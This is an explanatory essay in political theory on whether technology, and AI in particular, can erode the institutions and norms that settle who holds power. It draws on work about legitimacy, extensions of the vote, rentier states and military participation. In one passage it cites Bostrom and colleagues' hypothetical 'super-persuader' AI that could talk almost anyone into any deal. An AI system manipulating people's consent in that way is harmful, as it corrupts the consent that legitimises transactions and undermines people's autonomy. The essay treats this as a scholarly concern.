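# How Technology Can Weaken the Institutions That Allocate Power and the Norms of Legitimate Power

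## The argument and the terms it uses

Every society has lasting arrangements that settle who may rule, tax, use force and share out resources. These institutions include constitutions, elections, courts, councils of elders and chains of command. Scholars disagree about what keeps them in place. One argument is that they depend partly on material facts, such as how many people it takes to hold a fortress or copy a book, and that a new technology can change those facts while the rules stay the same. People may then stop agreeing on what makes power legitimate.

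A hypothetical village illustrates the steps. A council of elders controls its one deep well and decides who draws water on which days, and each household owes the elders some labour in return. Then a trader starts selling cheap pumps that reach the groundwater under any field. Within two dry seasons, a third of the households have their own supply. Nobody has voted the council out or changed its rules, so the elders still formally allocate the water. But households with pumps can ignore the rota without losing anything, and a few owners of strong pumps have started selling water to their neighbours on terms they set themselves. Some villagers now question why they ever owed the elders labour.

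The general argument has four premises:

1. Institutions that allocate power work only while certain material conditions hold.
2. A technology can change those conditions faster than the institution adapts, so that de facto power (what people can do in practice) departs from de jure power (what the rules assign to them).
3. The norms of legitimate power then weaken. These are the shared rules about who may hold power, how they may gain it and what they may do with it.
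4. AI does all this more widely, faster or less reversibly than earlier technologies did.

In the village, the material condition is that the council can keep people away from the only source of water. For states, defenders of the argument mostly point to a different condition, which is that rulers need the work and obedience of many people. They think AI may remove that need.

Premises 1 to 3 could be true in a world without AI, and premise 4 could be false even if the rest are true. None of these premises settles whether the change is bad. If the elders used the rota to keep three families in permanent debt, the pumps freed those families. But if the rota was the only thing that stopped the village from draining its groundwater, the pumps may leave everyone short of water in ten years.

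### Power over and power to

The argument is mainly about what the philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), calls "power over", a relation between agents in which one can affect another's interests, options, or beliefs and desires. He distinguishes it from "power to", which is the ability to get things done, such as a household's ability to raise water with a pump. Suppose Alice wants trade secrets from Bob, who works for a rival firm. If she breaks his arm, she affects his interests directly. If she threatens to have it broken unless he talks, she removes his option of staying silent unharmed. If she shows him evidence that publishing the secrets would benefit society, she might change what he believes and wants.

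A wide definition of power counts even honest argument as an exercise of power. The political theorist David Beetham uses a narrower definition in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He argues that persuasion leaves a person's freedom intact because it works only if the person agrees, and so does an offer that the person can easily refuse. For him, power over someone begins with force, manipulation, or the threat to withhold something the person needs. The wider definition is more useful here because printing presses and phones shift influence over belief as well as control over bodies and goods. Its drawback is that it includes some power that hardly needs justifying.

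"Power to" becomes "power over" when other people lack the ability and need what it produces. Beetham points out that land, tools or weapons give their holders social power only so far as the holders can exclude others from them. The well made the elders powerful because they could shut people out of it. They were gatekeepers, people whose control of a scarce tool, skill or channel forces others to go through them. The pumps' effect on power in the village therefore depends on how many households can afford one. The elders lose their hold over water if every household can, but if only six can, that hold passes to those six households.

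Lazar measures "power over" along three dimensions: degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and how secure the effects are. Control over whether someone lives or dies is power of a high degree, unlike control over which advertisements they see. Scope is the share of a person's life and choices that the power affects. Concentration is the number of people whom one agent has power over. The elders' power was high in degree, since nobody can live without water, and wide in scope, since farming also depends on water. It was not very concentrated, because it covered only the people in the village.

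Power can be high on one dimension and low on another. Someone who can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter, yet may decide the result of an evenly divided first-past-the-post election. According to Lazar, automated systems increase all three dimensions at once. A lender whose software disables a leased car after one missed payment has more power over the driver than a lender who must send a debt collector, because the penalty has become nearly certain. But Lazar describes most technologies as "force multipliers" in this sense, so the fact that AI amplifies power is not yet evidence for premise 4.

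### The institution, and the power its holders use

Economists usually take their definition of institutions from Douglass North, who called them "the rules of the game in a society". The institutions relevant here determine who holds allocational power and how it passes to someone else. Allocational power is the power to decide who gets what, including resources, offices, rights and burdens.

This definition has two levels that are easy to confuse. The village's rule that the five oldest heads of household sit on the council assigns power to people, and those five then use that power to assign water. Cheap pumps leave the rule unchanged but make the council seats less valuable. A cheap way to forge records of age would instead make it unclear who belongs on the council, while the well stayed as valuable as ever. Beetham makes a related distinction between the legitimacy of an individual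 power-holder and that of the whole system of power. An elder who lied about his age holds office wrongly even though the rules may be sound, while one who told the truth may hold office correctly under rules that nobody can defend any longer.

*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) gives the standard account of the difference between de jure and de facto power. De jure power comes from political institutions. A monarchy gives it all to the monarch, while a constitutional monarchy moves some of it to a parliament. A group has de facto power if it can impose its wishes without institutional authority, by revolting, hiring mercenaries, winning over the army or staging costly protests. This power depends on the group's wealth and on its capacity to act together when each member would rather let the others take the risks. Acemoglu, Johnson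 and Robinson model only wealth, because they know of no satisfactory theory of when groups manage to act together. This omission matters for the study of communication technologies, which may change how easily people organise without making them any richer.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, political institutions determine de jure power, and the distribution of resources determines de facto power. Together, the two kinds of power determine current economic institutions, such as property rights, and the political institutions of the next period. The economic institutions then shape who will be rich in the future, and the cycle repeats. It favours those who already have power or wealth, because people with de jure power tend to keep the institutions that gave it to them, and rich groups push for rules that keep them rich. A shock to de facto power can break this cycle, and the model includes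 changes in technology among the possible shocks.

The leading example that Acemoglu and colleagues give is a slow change in England. Until the sixteenth century, no group there could match the king's de facto power, except in civil wars over the succession. Changes in the land market and the growth of Atlantic trade then enriched landowners and merchants, and the formal rules changed to reflect the new balance of power after the Civil War of 1642 and the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Commerce drove the change more than any single invention did. In their view, the result was more secure property and a path to growth. In this case, a gap between de facto and de jure power led to a better institution.

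The gap can also persist without any formal change. Acemoglu and colleagues note that de facto power often affects only whether people respect a constitution or ignore it, and they cite Zimbabwe, where rulers were ignoring the constitution at the time of writing. Similarly, the village with its pumps still has its rules, but many households no longer follow them.

### What makes power legitimate

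Premise 3 is about norms, and its terms are the easiest in the argument to misunderstand. The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished three grounds for accepting authority. People may hold tradition sacred (the elders have always run the well). They may trust in rules and correct procedure (these five are the oldest, and the rule gives seats to the oldest). Or they may follow a leader they believe has exceptional personal gifts, which Weber called charisma.

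All three are facts about belief, so Weber's account concerns descriptive legitimacy, which a ruler or institution has when people think it has the right to rule. Normative legitimacy is actually having that right. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) stresses the difference because an institution can have one without the other for years. Volkswagen and Enron, for example, were seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. The paper adds that people grow reluctant to re-examine an institution once it has become part of daily life, so high public acceptance may reflect habit more than merit.

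Philosophers disagree about what gives someone the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political authority discusses five kinds of answer. On an instrumentalist view, an authority is legitimate because it gets people to carry out duties they would have even without it. On a consent view, it needs the agreement of its subjects. These two views differ on how the pumps affect the elders' right to rule. An instrumentalist would say that the council loses its right to ration water once rationing serves no duty, whatever the villagers think. A consent theorist might say that the council's claim on the remaining households has become stronger, since they could buy a pump but choose to keep coming to the well.

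Beetham rejects Weber's approach and replaces it with three conditions, which apply together and by degrees. Each has its own way of failing.

| Condition | Name for its failure | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Power follows established rules | Illegitimacy | An elder secretly sells places on the rota |
| Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | Water is plentiful, so a rota for scarce water has lost its point |
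| The ruled show consent through what they do | Delegitimation | Households stop turning up for their day's labour |

Beetham objects that Weber got the role of belief wrong. For Beetham, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. His example is the British electoral system, where voters still believed that elections should represent them, but first-past-the-post rules produced results further and further from the votes cast. The rules lost legitimacy before the public noticed, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

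A technology would most plausibly do its damage this way, without the villagers having to change their minds about anything. They still believe that somebody must ration water when it is scarce, but it is no longer scarce.

Beetham's test measures a system of power against the beliefs of the society in question. It is therefore more demanding than a descriptive test such as an opinion poll, but less demanding than a normative one based on a moral theory. People can still disagree about which beliefs a society shares, and Beetham grants that no final authority can settle what counts as an adequate justification. Some defenders of Weber think the dispute is partly misplaced. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Arthur Applbaum's view that Weber knew he was only describing beliefs, and that later readers blurred the distinction.

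To locate what has gone wrong in a particular case, Lazar also asks what the holders of power use it for, how they exercise it, and who they are. A good answer to one question does not guarantee good answers to the others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, public health authorities wanted phone apps that would support their contact tracers. The apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple controlled, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual tracing. They may have weighed privacy against health correctly, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

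Stone and Mittelstadt use the word "legitimacy" only for the question of who may exercise power, while Lazar also uses it for proper procedure. In their example, being much better with money than your friend does not entitle you to run your friend's finances. By the same reasoning, a pump owner who sells water cheaply and treats every customer alike has answered the questions of what and how, but not the question of who. Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that whenever the parties to a power relation or the kind of power changes, a new relation exists and needs its own justification. They are replying to the philosopher Himmelreich, who holds that AI raises no new demand for justification because it either works inside systems that were already coercive or does not make coercion more pervasive. They answer that the demand comes from the newness of the relation, not from coercion. If they are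 right, premise 3 has a modest reading that is easier to defend than the dramatic one. It requires only that people's existing norms were made for elders and do not yet cover pump owners, not that people abandon those norms.

### Concentration and permutation

Saying that power has "shifted" doesn't specify how. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes two "allocational" effects, concentration and permutation. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequal. At the limit, one person or organisation controls everything. (Lazar uses "concentration" slightly differently, to measure how many people one agent has power over.) Permutation means that future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence. At the limit, knowing who is powerful today would not help you predict who will be powerful tomorrow.

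Either can happen without the other. If the elders buy all the pumps and rent them out, power in the village becomes more concentrated but stays with the same people. If the groundwater is shallow under the poorest fields, the poor gain power and the elders lose it, and the village may end up no more unequal than before. People who dislike one of these outcomes may not mind the other. Bostrom and colleagues observe that randomly exchanging positions would on average benefit those who start at the bottom, but that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, rather than having a few of the poor change places with the rich.

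Their paper concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities. They claim that extreme concentration and extreme permutation are more likely during a transition to such AI than in ordinary times, though they do not predict either. Machines that replace labour would move income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. The first group to build a superintelligent system might gain a decisive lead. Rapid change would also produce permutation by ruining some firms and investors and making others rich by luck.

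### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 states a necessary condition, so the evidence against it would be an institution that kept deciding who gets what long after its supposed material condition had disappeared. Such cases are plausible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, calls institutions "almost by definition persistent", though it adds that they do sometimes change. An institution that collapses while its material condition still holds does not refute the premise, but many such collapses would make it less interesting, because something else would explain most of them. A possible example is hereditary rule, which Beetham says lost support as people stopped believing that birth confers superior qualities. A fair test of the premise identifies the condition from how the institution worked before it fell,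 rather than waiting for the fall and then choosing whatever changed just beforehand.

The village council might have survived the pumps by buying the first ones itself, or by noticing that the water table was falling and rationing groundwater instead of the well. Many historical adaptations like these would count heavily against premise 2, as would cases in which wealth or force changed hands before the technology arrived. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* raises a more general doubt with its claim that a sufficiently disruptive technology may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws in order to spread. If a technology cannot spread until an institution adapts, it cannot outpace that institution. This seems right for a diagnostic system that a hospital must approve before anyone uses it, but less convincing for a tool that people can buy and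 use without permission, such as the pump.

The difficulty with premise 3 is that a change in who *has* power does not by itself change anyone's view of who *should* have it. Villagers may regard a pump owner who charges ruinous prices as a thief, and may hold the old norm of fair shares more strongly after seeing someone break it. If a norm held or grew stronger while de facto power moved away from what it prescribes, that would be evidence against the premise. Cases in which a new norm replaces the old one are harder to classify. If the pump owners end up in an association with written rules and a yearly vote, the old norm has gone, but shared rules bind the powerful as much as they did before. Premise 3 is true in a strong sense only if there is a period in which shared rules bind the powerful less.

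Premise 4 compares AI with earlier technologies, and its wording favours its defenders. They need to show only that AI exceeds those technologies in breadth, speed or irreversibility, while an opponent has to deny all three. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives opponents part of a case on speed, since it finds that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety is critical. On breadth, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that AI might affect some norms directly, without first redistributing wealth or weapons. They imagine a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal. Consent now makes many transactions acceptable that would otherwise be wrongs, but it could not do so if a machine could produce it at will. Irreversibility is the hardest of the three to judge, because the clearest evidence for it is a failed attempt to undo a change.

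## Why rulers need the cooperation of many people

Almost everything a state does, such as collecting grain, guarding gates and copying out decrees, takes thousands of people. If enough of them stop work, the ruler's orders are not carried out. Defenders of premise 1 think that rulers put up with courts, parliaments and elections because they need this cooperation.

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that one man can hold down a million because many of them profit from his rule. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share the plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and under the six hundred, six thousand more govern provinces or handle money. By the end of the chain, millions have some small stake in the tyranny. The tyrant has only two eyes, so he also relies on his subjects to spy on one another. La Boétie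 thought guards could not explain a tyrant's power, since more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. He concluded that people could free themselves without attacking the tyrant if they "resolve to serve no more."

Almost two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume stated this as a general rule in *Of the First Principles of Government*. Because force is always on the side of the governed, he wrote, "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He meant the opinion that government is useful, that these particular people have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. Fear could not be the original source of a ruler's power, because a tyrant can physically overpower only a few people and frightens the rest only if they think that others will obey him. Opinion in this sense requires less than consent, since a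 peasant who has promised nothing may still believe that the king has a right to the throne. In a later essay, Hume disagreed with philosophers who based all government on a promise by its subjects.

Hume's rule depends on a physical fact he took for granted, that force consists of people, but it does not specify how many of them a ruler needs. In his own example, the sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who fought for him, by their opinion. The sultan needed the cooperation of only a small, well-armed group, and this did nothing for the peasants. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for institutions in general than for democracy, which would also require that rulers need the cooperation of many people.

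However, even a small group of indispensable supporters can produce something like a constitution. La Boétie noticed that tyrants tend to ruin their favourites, and he thought the favourites were fools to serve them. The economist Roger Myerson treats this as a problem for the ruler, who is tempted, after winning power, not to reward the people who helped. Potential supporters can foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can hold to account recruits only limited support. In Myerson's model, a leader who cannot win without supporters does better by accepting a limit on his power. He organises them into a court that could bring him down, which lets them trust his promises.

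### Acting together

Someone who refuses to serve a ruler while everyone else obeys goes to prison, but La Boétie wrote as if a nation could decide as one person. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) modeled this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. In his model, citizens can stop a ruler who violates their rights only if enough of them resist at once, and the ruler can try to prevent this by sharing the spoils with some of them.

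*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with a version of this game in which a leader faces two citizens, A and B. Robbing a citizen takes 6 units from her but gives the leader only 3, because the seizure destroys the rest. The robbery fails only if both citizens resist, and resisting is costly whether or not it works. If the leader robs both, each has a reason to resist if she expects the other to. But if he robs only A and gives B 1 of his 3 units, B gains by not resisting. A can foresee this, so she doesn't resist either. When selfish players play the game once, it has no stable outcome in which the leader robs neither citizen.

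Repeating the game creates such an outcome. Suppose A and B each resist every seizure, including one aimed at the other, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever stands by, both stop resisting for good and the leader robs them both from then on. B now has a selfish reason to defend A, because standing by would gain B one unit today but lose it six in every later round. With these payoffs, the arrangement can hold if the players value the next round more than a quarter as much as the present one.

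For this to work, A and B must agree on what counts as a seizure. Real citizens often disagree, and some may see a lawful tax where others see robbery. A constitution helps by defining the limit publicly. If the king may not tax without a vote of parliament, everyone who sees him do so knows that others have seen the same breach. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing because officials respect it out of self-interest. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) connect this to a wider literature that treats law as a focal point, an obvious signal that lets people coordinate when nobody is in charge. The written limit works only if resistance would succeed once people joined in, so it still depends on material conditions.

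Cason and Mui tested the game on 378 students in 42 sessions, using neutral labels instead of words like "leader" and "victim". Repeating the game helped less than Weingast's solution suggests. When the citizens could not communicate, leaders still robbed one and paid off the other at least half the time. Leaders also used what they remembered from earlier rounds. In one set of eight-round games, 13 leaders met resistance from both citizens in the first round, and 10 of them then targeted the citizen they had tried to buy off. Attempts to divide the citizens fell substantially when the citizens could send each other private messages, even though the messages were not binding. Joint resistance also became more common when the experimenters reshuffled the citizens' labels each round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted.

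The stakes were small, typically 25 to 40 US dollars per person at the American university, and nobody risked prison. Two students are also easier to organise than a country. Still, citizens resisted more under the kind of conditions premise 1 is about, when they could talk without the leader listening or when he could not tell who had defied him. Both conditions depend partly on the means people have to communicate and rulers have to watch them, so a constitution cannot guarantee either one by declaring it.

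### Why an elite would give away the vote

Weingast's model explains how a limit on rulers can last once people recognise it. It does not explain why an elite with all the formal power would create a new limit, such as by giving the vote to the poor, who are likely to use it to raise taxes on the rich. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. Their model has two groups, a rich elite and a poor majority.

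A simplified version needs two numbers. Let total income be 1, and let the elite receive a share θ of it, so that the poor have 1 − θ. If the poor revolt, they take everything, but the fighting destroys a share μ, so they end up with 1 − μ. (The 2000 paper defines μ the other way round, as the share that survives.) Revolt pays for the poor if

1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

Suppose that θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3. The poor have 0.5 now and would have 0.7 after a revolt, so they will revolt unless the elite gives them at least θ − μ, or 0.2. Giving up 0.2 leaves the elite with 0.3, which is better than losing everything. If μ were 0.6 instead, a revolt would leave the poor with 0.4, less than they already have, and the elite could safely give them nothing.

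This does not yet explain why the elite would give the poor the vote, since it could keep its power and pay the 0.2. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor can threaten revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a war or a slump, while the gains from a successful revolt last. Once the threat has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this beforehand. They therefore compare a revolt with a few periods of payments followed by a return to 0.5.

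Let q be the chance that the poor can revolt in any given period, and let β be the value they put on income in the next period relative to income now. Let x be the most that the elite can transfer in one period. It has a ceiling in the model because people shift their assets into untaxed production when taxes get too high. Payments made only under threat prevent a revolt if

x × [1 − β(1 − q)] ≥ θ − μ.

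The term in square brackets reduces the payment to account for periods in which it will not arrive. The table uses θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, as before, along with β = 0.9 and x = 0.3. It shows the poor's expected average income per period, weighting earlier periods more heavily.

| Course of events | Average income of the poor |
|---|---|
| The elite gives nothing and the poor do not revolt | 0.50 |
| The elite pays under threat, and a threat arises in one period in ten | 0.56 |
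| The elite pays under threat, and a threat arises in one period in two | 0.67 |
| The poor revolt | 0.70 |
| The poor get the vote and tax the elite in every period | 0.80 |

With these numbers, payments alone can prevent a revolt only if the poor can threaten one in at least 63 per cent of periods. Below that level, even a sincere offer of payments is not enough. Giving the poor the vote does work, because it changes who sets taxes after the threat has passed. The poor thus exchange temporary de facto power for de jure power that is meant to last.

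Surprisingly, a well-organised working class that can threaten revolt most of the time is less likely to win the vote by doing so, because the persistent threat makes the elite's promises credible. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, got a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions that revolts always succeed, that the elite cannot use force against them, and that the poor act as one player. The last assumption removes the coordination problem at the centre of Weingast's model, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge. Their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), relaxes some of these assumptions. There, the threats include strikes and demonstrations, and the elite can also choose repression, which it will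 do if that costs less than democracy. People have to carry out the repression, so its cost depends partly on how many soldiers and police it takes.

### Britain in 1832

Acemoglu and Robinson's leading example is the Reform Act of 1832, which lowered the property requirements for voting in Britain. It followed two decades of violence. Workers smashed machines in the Luddite riots of 1811 to 1816, cavalry charged a crowd demanding reform at Peterloo in 1819, and farm labourers rioted across southern England in 1830. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced reform in 1831, he told parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

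This is good evidence that fear of revolt moved the government, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. The act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote, including nearly all of the poor. By Acemoglu and Robinson's own reasoning, a reform that stops short of giving the poor a majority has no value as a commitment, because the new voters cannot force later governments to redistribute. They reply that a model with a middle class could produce extensions of the vote in stages. That is plausible, but it changes the explanation. The government may have given the vote to the middle class alone to separate it from the workers, much as a leader in Weingast's game pays off group B so that he can keep robbing group A.

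The later timing fits the theory better. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to widen the vote again. According to the historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson cite, Parliament was mostly hostile because it saw no need for reform. After an economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, it passed the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Inequality kept rising for decades after 1832. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for total inequality, rose from 0.400 for incomes in England and Wales in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. If any British reform committed the rich to sharing their income, it was the act of 1867 or the one that followed in 1884.

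Acemoglu and Robinson also consider three other explanations for the extension of the vote: that the elite's values changed, that rival parties were competing for new supporters, and that the middle class drove reform for its own ends. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to women gaining the vote, but claim that the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Because these pressures often coincided, researchers cannot determine from a single country's history how much each one mattered.

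### Evidence from other countries

Comparisons between countries give the theory some support. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports growing evidence that conflict over the distribution of income is common in transitions to democracy. It finds strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary falls in output and are more likely after large popular mobilisations. The link with temporary falls in output is especially useful because it fits the idea that the poor have a brief opportunity and must use it to get something permanent, while a theory that countries become democratic simply because they grow richer would not predict it.

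Elites have sometimes headed off revolt without giving up power. South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter over the next few years, both under pressure from the communist victory in China. Neither became a democracy until much later. Acemoglu and Robinson count these cases as support for their model, which predicts that concessions can work if they come before inequality has grown too large. The French case fits less well with the 2000 version of the model, which assumes that nobody can take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and lost the republic to a coup the next year. Their later book includes coups in the theory, which makes it more realistic but also means that extending the vote is only a limited commitment.

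The political scientist Carles Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, argues instead that high inequality and social conflict prevented full democracy in the nineteenth century because the rich had too much to lose. Oligarchies gave the vote only to well-off townspeople with moderate demands, which fits Britain's 1832 Reform Act well. In his account, universal suffrage became possible when assembly lines and electric motors raised the demand for semi-skilled workers. Average annual pay in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924, and owners of capital feared workers less as their incomes rose.

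Inequality blocks democracy in Boix's account but forces it in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model. In their later book, Acemoglu and Robinson move partway toward Boix by accepting that an elite with more to lose is more likely to choose repression. Both accounts support premise 1, but they rest on different material conditions. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, ordinary people matter because they are dangerous, while in Boix's they matter because the economy needs their skills and pays them well enough that they have little wish to expropriate anyone.

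*Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of this literature by von Knebel (2026), concludes that fear of revolt was probably not the main cause of modern democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democratic. This is a weak test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the threat can come from a general strike as well as an armed uprising. Von Knebel argues more convincingly that rulers needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers, and offered them political rights in return. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars, when governments depended most on mass armies. This version of the premise is the closest to La Boétie's, because people gain power by withholding something useful, even if they could not overthrow the ruler by force.

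Boix's figures also give reason for caution about every version of the argument. After the First World War, 28 countries, or 42 per cent of all sovereign states, had competitive elections and votes for all men. By 1940 only 13 did. Throughout those two decades, factories still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. Invasion accounts for some of the losses, but many democracies collapsed from within while the supposed material conditions for them still held. These collapses do not refute premise 1, but they show that a country can lose its institutions for reasons unrelated to whether its rulers need people's cooperation.

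### States that live on oil

A more direct test would remove the need for cooperation. Oil nearly removes the need for one kind. A government that sells oil abroad can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing the population much, and a small workforce, often foreign, can keep the wells running. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on such income. If rulers concede rights in exchange for taxes, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

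In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), a statistical study of 113 states from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found that the more a country depended on oil exports, the more authoritarian its government tended to be, even after he allowed for differences in income. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for three mechanisms. Oil-rich governments tax little and spend a lot, which reduces demands for a say in government. They can afford larger security forces. And growth based on oil may not bring the education and specialised jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise.

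Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that we can learn little about the effect of oil by comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark, because the two countries differed in many ways long before either produced oil. A country with weak institutions may also depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such tendency, and in many of their tests higher resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

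Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil production in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, and prices rose steeply. When Andersen and Ross split Haber and Menaldo's data at that point, oil appeared to hinder transitions to democracy only in the later years. This is a reasonable reply, because oil cannot free rulers from relying on taxpayers unless the government receives the revenue. It also limits the claim to a few decades in which many other things were changing.

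Even a solid correlation would leave the mechanism uncertain. In the rentier account, oil makes elites more independent of the people. Von Knebel, drawing on earlier work by Boix, gives an explanation that doesn't involve taxpayers, in which oil makes elites more afraid of the people. Factory owners who dislike a democratic government's taxes can move their capital abroad, but nobody can move an oilfield. Those who control one therefore have more to fear from a majority that can vote to tax it, and more reason to resist democracy.

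The evidence that oil helps autocracies survive is stronger than the evidence that it brings down democracies. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one. Defenders of premise 1 can correctly point out that Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, so its government never stopped depending on their cooperation. But this also makes the premise hard to test, because oil replaces only some taxpayers, and no country has yet run without police, clerks or an army.

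### Ideas, religion and habit

Another objection is that bargaining power leaves out most of the reasons institutions last. People obey because they believe God appointed the king, or because their grandparents obeyed. La Boétie and Hume, who supply the classic case for premise 1, thought so too. La Boétie considered custom the first reason for servitude. He argued that the first generation submits to force, and later ones obey without regret because they have never known anything else. Hume thought that age alone makes people feel a government has a right to rule. He added that a government can last for centuries even if those who own most of the property have no share in power, because people are attached to the old arrangement and would not support the owners if they tried to take over. The owners can gradually expand their power to match their wealth only where they already have a small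 formal share, as in the House of Commons.

This is a problem for any version of the argument in which institutions follow quickly from material facts. More recent research adds to it. Hadfield and Weingast cite studies in which people were more likely to obey legal rules that they believed treated them fairly, which a theory of threats alone would not predict. Greif and Rubin dispute the view, shared by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, that newly rich merchants tipped the balance of power against the English crown before 1688. Greif and Rubin find no evidence that merchants' voluntary contributions tilted the military balance, and note that Parliament had no army during the Glorious Revolution and could not credibly threaten to raise one. If they are right, the crown gave way for some reason other than Parliament's superior force.

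Much of this is compatible with premise 1, however, because beliefs and material conditions explain different things. The mamluks' beliefs determined whether they would fight for the sultan, but those beliefs mattered to him because he could not rule without soldiers. If a ruler no longer needs a group of people, its members may still believe that he has broken the law, but he loses nothing when they refuse to work for him. Religion and habit therefore affect whether people will cooperate, while technology affects how much a ruler loses if they do not. Hadfield and Weingast similarly complain that theories that assume a taste for obeying the law do not explain where that taste comes from. But it would be just as incomplete to assume that people will use whatever bargaining power they have, since La Boétie's peasants had plenty and did not use it.

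A ruler's own beliefs can also limit his power without any bargaining. A president who could ignore a court ruling and get away with it may obey because he thinks he should. The court then limits his power although nobody could enforce the ruling, so premise 1, that institutions work only while certain material conditions hold, is too strong as worded. But this limit lasts only if each new president shares the belief. If one does not, the court can restrain him only if clerks, police officers and soldiers will refuse his orders and he still needs them.

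## Weapons and the number of people needed to rule

The number of soldiers a ruler needs depends partly on the weapons and transport available to them. A new weapon or means of transport can change that number while the laws about who commands, taxes and votes stay the same. According to premise 2, the resulting mismatch between legal authority and military power can develop faster than institutions correct it.

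### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell proposed that despotism is likely when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Gunsmiths could make a flintlock musket almost anywhere, which in his view made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex, but scores of countries could produce them and smugglers could move them easily, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for independence. The atomic bomb worried him because only three or four countries could afford to build it.

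Orwell expected exceptions to his rule and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". The rule covers two different contests, one between a government and its own people and one between large states and small ones. A rifle that helps a Moroccan chief resist a European army may do nothing for the peasants who owe him taxes. The dates also do not fit the rule well. Britain gave all men the vote in 1918, during a war in which it used battleships, tanks and bombers, although Orwell believed that every military development after the rifle had strengthened the state against the individual.

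The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the idea more precise in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to the History News Network essay *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he regarded the ability to use violence as the only form of power that does not derive from another. He therefore expected a society's inequality to depend on its "military participation ratio", roughly the share of its people who fight. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) defines the ratio as the number of warriors per peasant, and reports that in Andreski's historical cases, more expensive weapons and training tended to lower it and make warriors richer relative to everyone else.

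Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose that warriors take a share s of the harvest, and that each warrior lives on k times as much as a peasant because he must also pay for horses, armour and training. Then

warriors per peasant = s / (1 − s) × 1 / k.

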